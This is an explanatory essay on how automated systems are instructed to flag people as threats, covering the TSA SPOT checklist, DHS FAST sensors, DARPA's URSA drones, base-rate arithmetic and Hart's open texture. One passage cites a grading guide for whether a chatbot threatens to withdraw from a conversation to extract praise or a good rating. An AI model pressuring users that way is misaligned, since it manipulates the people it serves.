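# How autonomous systems are told to recognise a threat among people

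## What a rule for recognising threats has to specify

Automated threat recognition is the use of machines to watch people in real places and pick out those who may be dangerous. Airports, police forces and armies have tried it with cameras, drones, phone apps and, in the last few years, language models that can process images. A threat label is the output that marks a person as dangerous, hostile or suspect. Somebody has to write the rule that decides who gets the label. The first difficulty is that cameras and microphones record light and sound, while the words "threat" and "combatant" refer to what a person means to do and to a legal status.

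Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, says older video software recognises only a narrow set of objects that its makers laboriously trained it on, and is often poor even at those. Newer software uses a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with written instructions and answers in words. An operator can type "tell me if anyone here looks threatening" and get a reply. Anyone can therefore tell the software what to look for by writing a rule, whereas engineers used to have to train it.

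### Identity, conduct and intent

"Recognising a threat" can mean three separate tasks. Identification establishes who someone is, usually by comparing their face with faces in a database. Activity recognition establishes what someone is doing, such as running, lifting an arm or carrying something long. The third task is to infer the person's intent or legal status.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act distinguishes "biometric identification", which establishes a person's identity by comparison with stored data, from an "emotion recognition system", which infers emotions or intentions from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Under *Recital 18*, an explanatory note, merely detecting a frown, a raised voice or an arm movement does not count as emotion recognition unless somebody uses it to infer an emotion, such as anger. In *Recital 44*, the EU's legislators expressed serious concerns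 about the scientific basis for such inferences, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person does so from one occasion to the next.

If a masked person runs towards a police line holding a pole, a system could correctly identify the person and the action but still not establish whether an attack is coming. Face recognition, using footage shot before the mask went on, might identify a student with no criminal record, and an activity detector might detect a person running towards police with a long object in the right hand. But the pole may have a banner rolled round it, and the runner may be getting away from something, trying to reach a friend who fell near the line, or about to hit someone. For those few seconds, all of these could look the same on camera.

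Under the law on protest, too, visible cues do not settle whether someone is a threat. In *General comment No. 37*, on the right of peaceful assembly (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee holds that wearing a mask does not in itself signify violent intent. People also cover their faces to make a point, to avoid reprisals or to protect their privacy, including from new surveillance technology. Carrying a weapon, or an object that could pass for one, is not necessarily enough to make someone's conduct violent. Whether it does depends on local weapons law, cultural practice, evidence of violent intent and the risk the object brings. To treat a participant as violent before any violence occurs, the authorities need credible evidence that the person is inciting others to violence that is likely to follow, intends violence and plans to act on it, or is about to become violent.

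An observer has to infer hostile intent, a person's purpose to attack, from behaviour. In war, the corresponding legal concept is direct participation in hostilities. Civilians lose their legal protection from attack only while they are directly participating. A civilian who runs towards soldiers with a long object may be attacking them or carrying a roof beam home, and he loses that protection only if he is attacking.

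A related distinction is between descriptive and normative judgements. An observer who says "He holds a pole" is describing what can be seen, while one who says "He is armed" is judging that what can be seen meets the terms of a rule. Experimenters have found that people answer differently depending on which kind of judgement they are asked for.

### The five parts of a rule

A rule for applying threat labels has to specify a category, a proxy, a threshold, an action and a way of dealing with doubt. The polygraph, or lie detector, is a useful example because scientists have studied it for a long time and governments have used it to look for spies among their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of US scientists, is the fullest assessment of that use.

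The category is the kind of person the rule is supposed to find. Even this was unsettled for the polygraph. Examiners asked employees whether they had ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, but the committee saw no sign of a clear and stable agreement on what counted as a truthful answer in any agency that used such questions, so an employee could believe she was lying while telling the truth.

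A proxy is something a sensor can measure that stands in for what the rule is meant to detect. The polygraph uses heart rate and similar bodily signs as proxies for deception. Fear of being judged a liar affects these signs, but honest people feel that fear too. The committee cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe guilty, may react just as examiners expect liars to react. A better sensor would not fix this, because it would only measure the same signs more accurately.

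The threshold is the score above which a system applies the threat label. A harmless person or object that gets the label is a false positive. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the committee, told IT World Canada that a threshold set too low classifies many truthful people as deceptive, while raising it classifies too many deceptive people as truthful.

The rule also has to specify what action follows from a label. A label can lead to a second look, a search, an arrest or a shot, and evidence that justifies one of these may not justify the next. The committee advised that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation and never as a basis for action against the employee. Similarly, the UN Human Rights Committee requires reasonable suspicion of a serious offence before police search a protester, but allows them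 to detain someone in advance only in the most exceptional cases and with proof that the person intends to commit or incite violence at a particular assembly.

Many systems require a person to approve the label before anyone acts on it. The protection this gives depends on whether that person really checks the label. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, turns the approval into a formality.

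A rule also has to specify what happens in doubtful cases, because otherwise the system will still decide them, in a way the rule's writer doesn't know. The UN committee acknowledges that the line between peaceful and violent assemblies is not always clear, and settles unclear cases with a presumption that an assembly is peaceful. A machine can be allowed to abstain by answering "cannot tell", which passes the case to a person or leads to no action. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, asked two people whether a security operator would need to look at various clips, and allowed them to answer Yes, No or Unsure. Of the 30 clips that both people watched, each independently chose Unsure for the same two. One showed a scene of threatening stares, and the other showed a dead whale that burst while someone was cutting it open. The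 automated systems in the same study had to answer Yes or No.

### Four ways to instruct a machine

The oldest method is a written checklist, under which a person counts as a threat if they show enough of the listed features, such as wearing a mask, carrying a pole or running. A checklist fails because harmless people have the listed features and an attacker who knows the list can avoid them. The first keyword filters on websites could also be evaded. They caught exact matches, and users got round them with minor changes of spelling, according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a Spotify paper on policing online content.

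The rule-maker can supply labelled examples instead of writing the features down. People sort thousands of pictures into "threat" and "no threat", and a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to classes, is adjusted until it reproduces the sorting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier is not given the policy that the labellers followed and has to infer it from what the examples have in common. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), illustrated the same problem with a father who bares his head at a church door and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The example alone doesn't show whether it matters that the father used his left hand or moved slowly, but a child has common sense to help him decide. Learning from examples fails when the machine picks up an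 accidental resemblance. If most of the attackers in the pictures wear black, for instance, it treats black clothing as evidence of attack.

When a rule uses a score with a cut-off, the machine returns a number and the operator decides how high it must be to count as a threat. Mokhtari and colleagues show the effect of changing the cut-off, using a program that scores sounds such as gunshots, screams and crashes. Viewers had marked the violent or dangerous stretches of video and noted whether sound had helped them decide. With the cut-off at 0.3, the program detected a violent sound in 44% of the stretches where sound had helped and in 12% of those where it had not. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raised these figures to 71% and 41%. The program was also far better at detecting some kinds of incident than others, picking up 76% of the shootings but only 11% of the abuse at 0.3. A cut-off fails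 because changing it can only reduce misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse, and the same cut-off gives a different balance between the two for each kind of incident.

The newest method is to instruct a model in ordinary sentences. The rule is quick to change because one only has to edit the text, whereas a classifier would need new examples and new training. OpenAI, which promotes this approach, acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its own policy-reading model. The method fails because the model's answer can depend on features of the wording that the writer never considered. Palla and colleagues report that using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing the punctuation, can significantly change what a model decides. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a tool that turns written rules about access to computer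 systems into code, warns that repeated runs on the same sentence may extract different content. When Mokhtari and colleagues told a video-describing model to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them, the model ended 91% of its descriptions with a statement that none were visible, sometimes just after describing a gun.

Working systems combine these methods. OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find material that needs attention, then uses a slower model to check that material against a written policy.

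### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

However a system receives its instructions, how useful its threat labels are depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the people observed, which is independent of the system. The National Research Council lists three factors that determine how often any diagnostic test errs in each direction: its accuracy, its threshold, and the base rate.

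Suppose a camera system watches 100,000 people, 10 of whom are real threats. It detects 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless people, which would be extraordinary accuracy for a system that infers intentions. On average, it will flag about 10 threats and about 1,000 harmless people, so only about 1% of the people it flags are threats. This share is called the positive predictive value.

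With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is

positive predictive value = *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f·*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Raise the base rate to 1 in 100, as might happen at a checkpoint where officers already have good reason to expect trouble, and the same machine looks respectable:

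| | 1 threat in 10,000 people | 1 threat in 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Real threats | 10 | 1,000 |
| Real threats flagged (99%) | 9.9 | 990 |
| Harmless people flagged (1%) | 999.9 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | about 1% | 50% |

A vendor could truthfully call the system "99% accurate" in both columns, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate in the first. For half of the alarms to be real at the lower base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

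The National Research Council calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took a polygraph test. It assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supported. If the threshold is low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. With a stricter threshold, only 41 people fail and over 99.5% of employees are classified correctly, but the test is nearly worthless for finding spies because 8 of the 10 pass.

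Whether a positive predictive value of 1% is acceptable depends on what happens after the system flags someone. If a guard just glances at a screen, a thousand unnecessary glances may be acceptable to find ten attackers. If the person is arrested, the same error rate is a disaster, and if the person is shot, it is even worse. Doctors can use poor first tests because they usually have a better second one, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. In the example above, a second check with the same error rates would cut the 1,010 flagged people to about 20, half of them real threats, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first check's. They mostly won't be independent if the second check looks for the same raised arm in the same footage.

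This arithmetic assumes that the 99% and the 1% are known. Measuring them requires ground truth, which is independently established fact that labels can be checked against, and this is hard to get for intentions. In 1975 a polygrapher told the Minnesota legislature that he had given more than 20,000 tests and that nobody had ever shown him to be wrong (Skeptical Inquirer, 2005). This was very likely true, because examiners usually give the test when other evidence is weak, and people who take the result as final seldom investigate further. A related problem, called selective labels, is that outcomes are known only for the people a system singled out, so its misses go unseen.

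### Open texture

Hart's chapter explains why writing a better rule helps less with these errors than one would hope. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle or roller skates count. General words work because everyone agrees on the familiar cases, but new cases keep turning up that share only some features of the familiar ones. The wording doesn't settle these cases, so somebody has to choose. Hart called this the open texture of rules.

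He gave two reasons for it beyond the looseness of language. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles had chosen quiet over motor-cars but had never weighed quiet against a child in an electric toy car, so they made no decision about the toy that an interpreter could discover. Similarly, an official who tells a camera to look for armed protesters has probably thought about knives and guns, but has probably not decided how many banner-carriers the police may stop to catch one person who swings a pole.

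Adding detail to a definition can make it vague in a new place. Suppose that the official defines "armed" as "carrying an object that can cause injury". The definition now covers the pole, but it also covers umbrellas and walking sticks. Adding "in a manner that suggests use as a weapon" excludes the walking sticks, but the machine must then decide what a manner suggests. Hart argued that interpretive rules cannot end this, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting. The official can instead replace the vague category with a measurable proxy, such as "holding a long object above shoulder height". That rule catches everyone who waves a flag and misses a man who jabs at waist height. Hart used the term "formalism" for turning a few features of the plain case into a fixed test, and he objected that this settles future cases "in the dark".

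In recent work with language models, even narrow or detailed definitions of a threat have left some cases to judgement. Mokhtari and colleagues first gave a model that tags speech a definition of "threat" that included giving orders, and it marked 715 lines of dialogue, many of them ordinary commands in films. When the definition was limited to threats of violence, the model marked 129. This was a large improvement, but someone must still decide whether "you'll be sorry" threatens violence. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a much more detailed guide for grading whether a chatbot has threatened its user. Under this guide, a chatbot's statement that it will withdraw from a conversation is a threat if the chatbot uses it to extract something "beyond civil conduct", such as praise or a good rating. The grader therefore has to decide what counts as civil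 conduct.

Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller thought that even the plain cases were less plain than Hart supposed. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would apply to a military truck from the Second World War, set on a pedestal there as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule applies to it. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) adds the ambulance and the wheelchair as further puzzles. Fuller objected that Hart had reduced interpretation to finding out what single words refer to. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart saw a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty, whereas Fuller insisted that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself.

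If Hart is right, a threat-recognition system could decide the core cases and abstain on the borderline ones. If Fuller is right, detecting a rifle perfectly would still not establish whether its holder is an attacker, a plain-clothes officer or an actor on a film set. Fuller's view is more convincing where the category is itself about purpose, as with hostile intent. But Hart also observed that fixed rules work well where one easily recognised fact nearly always outweighs the circumstances. Some security rules are like that, such as "nobody beyond this fence", which a camera can apply using only a person's position. For conduct too varied for such a rule, Hart noted, the law sets a loose standard such as "reasonable care", leaves people to apply it as they act, and relies on a court to correct them afterwards.

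## A points checklist for suspicious behaviour at airports

Between 2007 and 2012, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, spent about $900 million on Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme for picking out dangerous travellers. TSA wrote a complete rule that told staff to look for listed signs, add up the points, and act when the total reached a threshold. People did the observing, but a machine could follow the same kind of rule. The public record on SPOT is unusually full because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it several times.

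By 2012 about 3,000 behaviour detection officers worked at 176 airports. According to the TSA's strategic plan, their job was to find people with "the intent to do harm", which the agency called mal-intent, and people with links to terrorist networks.

### How officers scored a passenger

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) describes the procedure. Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and exchanging a few words with passengers. They looked for clusters of behaviour that suggested stress, fear or deception and were unusual for that checkpoint. TSA's planners assumed that one officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds.

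When a passenger's points reached the first threshold, the officers took the passenger and any companions aside for a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which together lasted 13 minutes on average. The conversation was meant to find out why the passenger had behaved that way, but the officers kept adding points during it. If the total passed a second threshold, or if they found something like a forged document, they called the police, who could release, question or arrest the passenger.

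TSA kept the list of signs secret until The Intercept (2015) published a leaked copy with 92 items. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms scored one point each. Arrogance, a rigid posture and a "cold penetrating stare" scored two each, and appearing to be in disguise scored three. Officers also deducted points from people they thought unlikely to be terrorists. A married couple lost two points if both were over 55, and individuals lost one point from the age of 55 for women and 65 for men. Once a passenger reached the first threshold, officers also scored unusual possessions, such as almanacs or large numbers of prepaid phone cards, and signs of deception, such as fast blinking.

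Good Morning America's *Yawning, Whistling Might Get You Flagged at Airport Security* lists further signs from the leaked copy, including a face "pale from recent shaving of beard". TSA would neither confirm nor deny the list. It told The Intercept that no single behaviour was enough for a referral, and that auditors checked that officers judged passengers by behaviour, not race. A former manager of behaviour detection officers said that virtually every passenger would show several of the signs, which let officers justify stopping anyone they liked. If he was right, officers may have used the points to support suspicions they had already formed.

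### Whether the signs indicate deception

GAO's auditors reviewed four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), which together covered more than 400 studies of how well people detect lies by watching behaviour. Observers were right 54% of the time on average, little better than chance. One of the meta-analyses found that people whose jobs had trained them, such as police officers, did no better than anyone else. GAO also cited a separate 2007 meta-analysis, which found that liars in experiments moved their hands and feet less, though people generally expect liars to move them more.

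The auditors also found a 2010 study of a similar programme at an airport abroad. Security staff there were more likely to want to question passengers picked for their behaviour than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers picked for their behaviour with others who looked similar. They concluded that the original difference was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

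The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, replied that most of this research concerned trivial lies told in laboratories, whereas an attacker at a checkpoint has everything at stake. GAO answered that the pooled studies included some high-stakes lies, such as those of murder suspects in police interviews. DHS also argued that SPOT tried only to identify people showing simple emotions such as fear, whom officers then sent for closer screening, rather than liars or terrorists as such. It quoted a 2008 report by the National Research Council, which found that scientific support for reading mental states from behaviour was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for "highly complex states". DHS did not include the council's example of such a state, terrorist intent, which GAO gives in a footnote.

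This defence makes the rule easier to believe but much less useful. Officers may well be able to see that someone is frightened, but many people at airports are frightened because they are late, hate flying or dislike being searched. The defence includes no evidence that fear distinguishes attackers from these people.

### Whether officers applied the rule alike

Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the signs differently, and TSA managers agreed that some definitions were subjective, although a points system is supposed to produce the same answer whoever applies it. Across 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, officers averaged 1.57 referrals per 160 hours of work, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26. At least 76 officers were not involved in any referral during the two years.

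The airport where an officer worked explained far more of this variation than the officer's experience, performance scores, age, race and other personal characteristics, which together accounted for about 3% of it. TSA suggested that airports differ in their passengers, their airlines and how readily the local police respond, but it could not supply the data to check this. A more direct test would be to show several officers the same footage and compare the scores they gave. TSA listed this as a planned measurement in 2012 but had not done it when GAO reported.

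The auditors also could not tell whether officers were choosing whom to stop by race. The SPOT database had no field for race, so nobody could compare the people officers stopped with the people they let through. Five of the 25 officers said they had seen profiling at their airports, and 20 said they had not. At Newark, TSA's investigators concluded that a manager had directed some profiling, and the agency fired him.

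### The department's comparison with random selection

TSA deployed SPOT at airports across the country before anyone had tested whether it worked. Early trials in New England had only examined whether officers could carry out the procedure. DHS then paid a contractor for a validation study, which appeared in April 2011. At 43 airports, officers searched 23,265 passengers they had chosen by points and 71,589 they were supposed to choose at random. The study counted a passenger as "high-risk" if the search turned up a forged document or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police made an arrest. It reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find such a passenger, depending on which outcome was counted.

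GAO objected first to the way the study counted arrests. Suppose that officers searched passengers who reached 5 points and called the police at 8. A passenger chosen by points needed at most 3 more during the search for the police to be called, while one chosen at random usually needed all or nearly all 8. Since an arrest required the police to be there, the passenger chosen by points was more likely to be arrested even if both behaved the same way during the search. In the study, every randomly chosen passenger who was arrested had a forged document or a prohibited or illegal item, while most of those chosen by points were arrested for other reasons, such as an outstanding warrant or public drunkenness.

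The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen, so they may have searched the random ones less thoroughly. This could have affected the counts of forged documents and illegal items, even though the head start in points would have affected those counts less. The random selection was also poor. At one airport, officers called out any number they thought of, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger. Some airports excluded types of passenger that local managers thought it unreasonable to search. The mix of travellers also changes with the season, and 61% of the random searches took place between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches.

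DHS replied that these limitations were too small to overturn the result and that its panel of outside advisers agreed SPOT was substantially better than chance. GAO pointed out that the panel had met for one day, without seeing the list of signs, the data or the final report. GAO judged the study inconclusive, so SPOT may still have had some value.

The contractor had also examined 247,630 past referrals and found that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. When GAO reran the analysis on the full data, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk. DHS called GAO's statistics misleading, and GAO considered the data unreliable. Both counts are also doubtful because officers had already picked out everyone in the data. A passenger picked out without fidgeting had usually shown some other sign,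 perhaps a more telling one, and this alone could make fidgeting look like a sign of innocence.

### Selective labels

This is an instance of selective labels, a problem that arose at airports in several steps.

TSA had no confirmed attackers whose behaviour it could compare with the checklist. Between May 2004 and August 2008, officers referred 152,000 travellers for extra screening and 14,000 of them to the police, who made about 1,100 arrests, according to GAO figures summarised by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. TSA identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases.

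Officers then examined only the people they had chosen. TSA recorded about 108,000 referrals in the 30 months to August 2012, while some 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints of SPOT airports in two years, a rate of roughly one referral for every 15,000 passengers. The rest still went through the metal detectors, but nobody looked into their intentions. An attacker who stayed calm on a scouting trip would have left no trace in the data, just like a calm tourist. In its 2012 plan, TSA said it should measure how many high-risk passengers its officers missed, and acknowledged that it was not collecting that figure.

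Without that information, TSA tracked the programme by counting arrests and calls to the police. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, officers at the 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals. They passed about 8,700 of these to the police, who arrested 365 people, or 0.6% of those referred. The database listed six reasons for arrest: forged documents, illegal presence in the country, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, had warned in 2008 against counting the capture of drug smugglers and people with warrants as success in finding terrorists. Someone with an unpaid fine and a warrant may well sweat at the sight of an officer without being a danger to the aircraft.

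Finally, the extra scrutiny itself produced arrests. Police could run a criminal background check on a passenger whom officers had referred and find an outstanding warrant. If a passenger who had not been referred had the same kind of warrant, nobody found out. Even a list of signs chosen at random would have led to some arrests, and an agency that looked only at those arrests could have believed the list was working. Adding more such referrals to the database would not have corrected this, and a classifier trained on them would have learned whom officers stop and what police then find.

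The misses became known only through other investigations. GAO found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times, and officers had stopped none of them. Security Magazine reported that GAO could not establish whether behaviour detection officers were on duty at the checkpoints these people used. The 16 also seem to have been travelling to prepare for attacks, for example to train, rather than to attack those flights, so they may have had little reason to be afraid. GAO (2011) had recommended that TSA find out whether it could study airport video of such people, which would have provided a small sample of real plotters whom the checklist had not selected.

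### Sensors that read pulse, breathing and expression

Meanwhile, DHS's research branch tried to measure mal-intent with machines in a project called Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST). The project was based on what it called the theory of malintent, which holds that planning to do harm changes the body in ways that sensors can detect. According to Defense Daily, the sensors measured heart rate, breathing, body heat and fleeting facial expressions. Popular Science (2011) also lists blinking, eye movements and voice pitch. The programme's manager, Robert Burns, said that relying on such measurements avoided random profiling.

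The FAST researchers avoided the problem of selective labels by assigning participants their intentions. DHS slides show that they put people into a "Malintent" or a "No Malintent" group, then had everyone show identification to a guard and go through the screening. An algorithm then selected people for further questioning. Since the researchers knew which group everyone belonged to, they could count misses as well as false positives.

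In a test in Maryland, 140 paid volunteers walked through two trailers fitted with the sensors. Those in the malintent group had to try to smuggle a "disruptive device" past the sensors. In These Times' *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'* reports that John Verrico, a DHS spokesman, claimed 78% accuracy in detecting mal-intent and 80% in detecting deception. Neither figure separates smugglers the system missed from harmless people it flagged. So few airport passengers intend harm that even a false positive rate far below 22% would make nearly every alarm false.

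The larger weakness is in the ground truth. The researchers knew what they had told each volunteer to do, but a volunteer told to carry a harmless device does not intend to hurt anyone. He knows that the researchers approve, and he is paid whether or not the sensors catch him. His pulse may rise because he wants to do the task well or is enjoying the game. The innocent volunteers were unrealistic too, because they had no flight to miss and no reason to fear a false accusation. DHS dismissed laboratory studies of lying on much the same grounds when it defended SPOT. The test shows at most that the sensors could often tell people with a secret task from people without one.

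DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* (2011) states that FAST was meant to help officials test how well current screening methods evaluated suspicious behaviour. DHS did not present it as ready to replace existing checks. GCN (2011), a trade publication on government technology, reported that researchers were still testing whether results differed between men and women, smokers and non-smokers, and healthy people and those with heart trouble. If they did, a single threshold would produce more false positives in some groups than in others.

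### Behaviour detection after the audits

In 2013 GAO recommended that DHS limit SPOT's funding until TSA had scientific evidence for the signs. DHS refused, arguing that fewer officers would weaken the other layers of airport security, so GAO referred the matter to Congress. TSA later cut the funding and reduced its list to 36 signs, which still included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are.

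TSA also gathered 178 sources to support the new list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reviewed all of them and found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites rather than research. Only three of the 178 offered valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them for. Those three supported eight of the 36 signs, seven of them with a single source each, and the other 28 had no valid evidence.

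BuzzFeed reported at the time that the programme still had some 2,400 officers and cost $186 million. In a wider review later that year, GAO (2017) found that TSA had data on how well its baggage screening and explosives-sniffing dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection.

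## Drones that test people for hostile intent

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in which a drone would speak to a stranger in the street, shine a light on him or make a loud noise. Software would then treat his response as evidence of whether he meant to attack. Behaviour detection officers at US airports, by contrast, mostly watched passengers and waited for one of the listed signs to appear.

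DARPA wanted these drones for fighting in cities, where attackers can hide among civilians, and soldiers have to patrol on foot to find them. According to the programme's web page, *URSA*, soldiers would supervise machines that found and positively identified hostile people before troops came into contact with them.

### From the checkpoint to the street

Philip Root, the Army lieutenant colonel who managed URSA, compared it to a military checkpoint. In an interview for Nextgov's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), he described a van speeding towards soldiers at 55 miles an hour. The soldiers have 15 seconds, in which the van covers about 370 metres, to work out whether it is full of explosives or children, and it would look the same from outside in either case.

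The soldiers therefore put out a stop sign. If the driver goes past it, they send up a flare or fire warning shots, depending on their orders about the use of force. The driver's response to each step gives them some information about what the driver intends. Root said that driving past one sign, or even several, does not make the van a target, but that at some point the soldiers say, "You've failed a number of tests here." He did not say how many tests that takes.

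URSA was supposed to do the same thing without the checkpoint. Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* describes a drone that spots an unknown person, flies closer, gives a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and watches what he does. It may repeat this several times. A human then receives the record of his responses, with video and his location, and helps decide what to do.

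GCN reported a longer scenario that DARPA had written for companies bidding for the work. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual pedestrian routes. A drone warns him by loudspeaker, and he runs into a building. Later someone leaves by a different door at the far end, and URSA confirms it is the same man. A second drone finds him heading for a restricted area again, sets off a flash-bang device at a safe distance, and gives a sterner warning. A third flies directly in front of him and puts a harmless laser dot on him. He keeps walking in the same direction with the same gait, and URSA alerts its human supervisor.

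Some of what makes the man seem guilty by the end could be innocent. One of the messages Root suggested for the drones recommends going to the nearest building, as he did. He may have left by the other door because it was closer to home. The case against him also depends on URSA recognising him correctly when he came out. If it had matched the wrong person, it would have combined one man's running away with another's refusal to stop.

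### What three ignored warnings are worth

Root gave no figures for how people respond to such warnings, but invented figures can show how the method works and where it is weak. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is an attacker, and attackers ignore a warning 80% of the time while everyone else ignores it 20% of the time. Attackers are then four times as likely to ignore it. This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly ignoring a warning suggests that someone is an attacker.

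Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds, here the number of attackers compared with the number of harmless people:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds that a person is an attacker start at 1 to 999. One ignored warning raises them to 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. If the warnings are independent, three ignored warnings multiply the odds by 4 three times, giving 64 to 999, or about 6%. The table applies this to 100,000 people, of whom 100 are attackers. Its last column shows the result if a single cause explains all of a person's failures.

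| Warnings ignored | Attackers remaining | Harmless people remaining | Probability of being an attacker, if independent | Probability if one cause explains every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 80 | 19,980 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 64 | 3,996 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 51 | 799 | 6.0% | 0.4% |

Even in the favourable case, a soldier who treated everyone who failed three tests as an attacker would be wrong about 94% of the time. A person would have to fail five independent tests before the probability that they were an attacker reached about half. If 1 in 100 drivers at a checkpoint were an attacker, a driver who failed three independent tests would have a 39% probability of being one.

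Independence is the weak assumption. It requires that a harmless person who ignored the first warning is no more likely than any other harmless person to ignore the second. But a deaf man who did not hear the first loudspeaker warning will not hear the second either, so the soldiers learn nothing new from his second failure. If whatever made someone ignore the first warning, whether deafness or determination, also makes him ignore the next two, then three failures provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability stays at 0.4%. Software that multiplied anyway would report 6%, which is 15 times too high.

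The truth would probably lie somewhere between these cases, but even a fairly small group of people who cannot respond would keep the probability low. Suppose that 5% of people, attackers included, cannot hear or understand the message, and that the rest respond independently to each warning, with the overall rates for a single warning still at 80% and 20%. Someone who fails to respond to three warnings then has about a 1% probability of being an attacker. More warnings could raise this to about 2% at most, because even if every attacker ignored every warning and every harmless person who understood it obeyed at once, 100 attackers would remain among about 5,000 harmless people.

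Root listed deafness and noise as possible reasons for not responding, and said the drone would then have to try another method, such as a laser on the ground. DARPA's scenario likewise goes from a loudspeaker to a flash-bang to a laser dot. Changing the signal can rule out causes such as deafness, but it doesn't account for a man who understands all three warnings and keeps walking because his child is on the other side of the junction. The problem is worse for the van, because all the tests fall within 15 seconds. A driver who has turned round to shout at the children may miss both the sign and the flare, and one whose brakes have failed will drive past every warning.

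The likelihood ratio of four may also change once attackers know about the test. If they learn to ignore only 10% of warnings while harmless people still ignore 20%, then ignoring a warning becomes evidence that a person is harmless. Three independent failures to respond to a warning would reduce the probability that the person is an attacker from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000.

A hostile person can pass the test by obeying, but this is harder at a checkpoint than on the street. A bomber who wants to reach the soldiers at a checkpoint cannot stop at the sign and still carry out his attack. On the street, someone who is only scouting a base can turn north when a drone tells him to and come back an hour later.

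### People who stay outdoors

Root preferred to describe URSA as a way to get civilians out of danger rather than to find targets. Before a patrol arrived, a drone might announce that US forces were approaching and that this was not a good day to be outside. If harmless people left, soldiers would meet fewer of them by surprise and have fewer people to assess, which could be useful even if the software never labelled anyone.

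He then drew a much stronger conclusion, telling Nextgov, "Anyone left would then have hostile intent." He took this back in his next answer, saying that a person who stayed outside might have a very good reason and that staying did not mean the person was hostile in any way.

The same invented numbers show that the correction is right. The district has 10,000 people, including 10 attackers, who all stay outside. If 95% of the harmless people go indoors, about 500 remain, and only 2% of the people outside are attackers. For attackers to make up even half of those outside, 99.9% of the harmless people would have to leave. The announcement would have to reach almost everyone in a language they understood, and they would all need somewhere to go. Street traders, people without homes and people looking for relatives would be among the most likely to remain. Attackers could also go indoors and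 wait.

The two remarks would produce very different rules. Under the first, staying outside is enough to label someone a threat, even if they cannot leave. The second treats staying outside as weak evidence, which a person or machine would have to combine with stronger evidence.

### Anger, fear and missing data

Root said that suspects who become angry under interrogation are often innocent, because they are furious at being caught up in the matter. Similarly, someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone that confronted him. A camera that only watches can also misread behaviour, but a drone that intervenes can provoke the anger or rock-throwing itself, and software that counted these as hostile would then label the people it had provoked as threats.

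He also admitted that the drones might terrorise the population and could make the situation "absolutely" worse. In the table, about 20,000 harmless people and 80 attackers have failed to respond after one warning. If the next step is a flash-bang, soldiers would use it on about 250 harmless people for every attacker. Root wanted to avoid this by starting the tests only where there was already some suspicion, and by not frightening people who had given no grounds for it. That would help, but the first suspicion would have to come from something a sensor can observe passively, such as a person leaving the usual footpath, and errors at that stage would affect who had to face the drones.

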